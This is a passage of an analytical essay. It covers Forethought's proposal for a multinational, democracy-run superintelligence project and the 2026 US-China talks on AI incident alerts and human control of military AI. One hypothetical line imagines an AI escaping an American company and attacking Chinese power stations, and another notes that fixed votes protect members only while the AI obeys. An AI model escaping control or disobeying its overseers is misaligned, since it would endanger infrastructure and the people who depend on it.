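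This requires AI progress to be very fast, last a long time and happen mostly inside one project. If the project still needed foreign factories, their owners could demand a say. The doubts about whether AI can overcome nuclear deterrence also apply to the claim about disarming other countries.

The project might end up ruling everyone, so Forethought would rather have governments run it than a company. It prefers several governments to one because the others could oppose a member that became more authoritarian. Forethought would limit votes to democracies, mainly because the United States would never give so much power to the whole world. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought a strong leader or the military would govern well, compared with only 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

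It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from replacing a single ruler with a hundred million voters, which multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million. Including all of humanity would multiply that number by less than a hundred. But voters in rich democracies are not a random sample of humanity, and a hundred million of them could leave out whole religions and ways of life.

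The members would run the project under temporary rules and negotiate permanent ones after a fixed number of years, when they could get advice from superintelligence. Each would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country could take over a system of one vote per person by creating millions of digital citizens. Giving each country one vote would mean that about a hundred small countries each had at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares can become badly out of date. Britain and France still have the permanent seats on the UN Security Council they received in 1945, and India has none. Forethought claims only that the danger of an accidental world government counts in favor of its plan, not that the plan is best overall.

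### The countries left out

The model for the temporary rules is Intelsat, an organization that several Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members replaced its temporary rules with permanent ones in 1973. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second satellite network did little harm, but a second superintelligence project would mean a race.

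Forethought expects countries outside the coalition to consider stealing its AI, skipping safety precautions to catch up, or bombing it, so it wants the coalition to give them large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their independence. It also notes that a coalition would be harder to threaten than a single country, because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. That would protect the project, but it would also leave outsiders less able to enforce the coalition's promises. China would be in the position of the declining state in Fearon's argument.

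China might accept such an arrangement if it could keep enough AI of its own to defend itself, or if it had a guaranteed share of the resources of space. The coalition would then have to stop short of dominance, which some members might regard as the purpose of the project. Vietnam and Ethiopia would have less to bargain with. They would be safer if the coalition gave them robots, power stations and AI that they controlled on their own territory, rather than yearly payments that it could stop at any time.

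Even members would be taking a risk, because by the time the temporary rules expired, a few governments or the project's own managers might be strong enough to refuse to negotiate. Fixed votes would protect a small member only as long as the AI obeyed the result.

### How far Washington and Beijing have come

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. Shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents. He left American chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

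In a fact sheet on the results of the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted America to stay ahead.

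Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

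At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account includes no reply from Trump on the subject, but it reports that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety rules for AI. But Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

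The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule for all military decisions that use AI would cover far more and be harder to define, because human involvement could be minimal. If a ship has ten seconds to shoot down a missile, for example, a sailor may only have time to press a button when the AI prompts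 it.

The alert channel could prevent a disastrous misunderstanding. If an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese power stations, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. But the warning would also reveal what American AI could do, so officials might delay it.

None of these arrangements limits how far either country may pull ahead. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new restrictions to test the improved relations. An agreement to address the shift in power would have to cover chips or the AI that runs on them. The Americans and Soviets opened their hotline in 1963 and took nine more years to agree to limit nuclear missiles, even though each side could count the other's launch sites by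 satellite. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, Washington and Beijing will have much less time.
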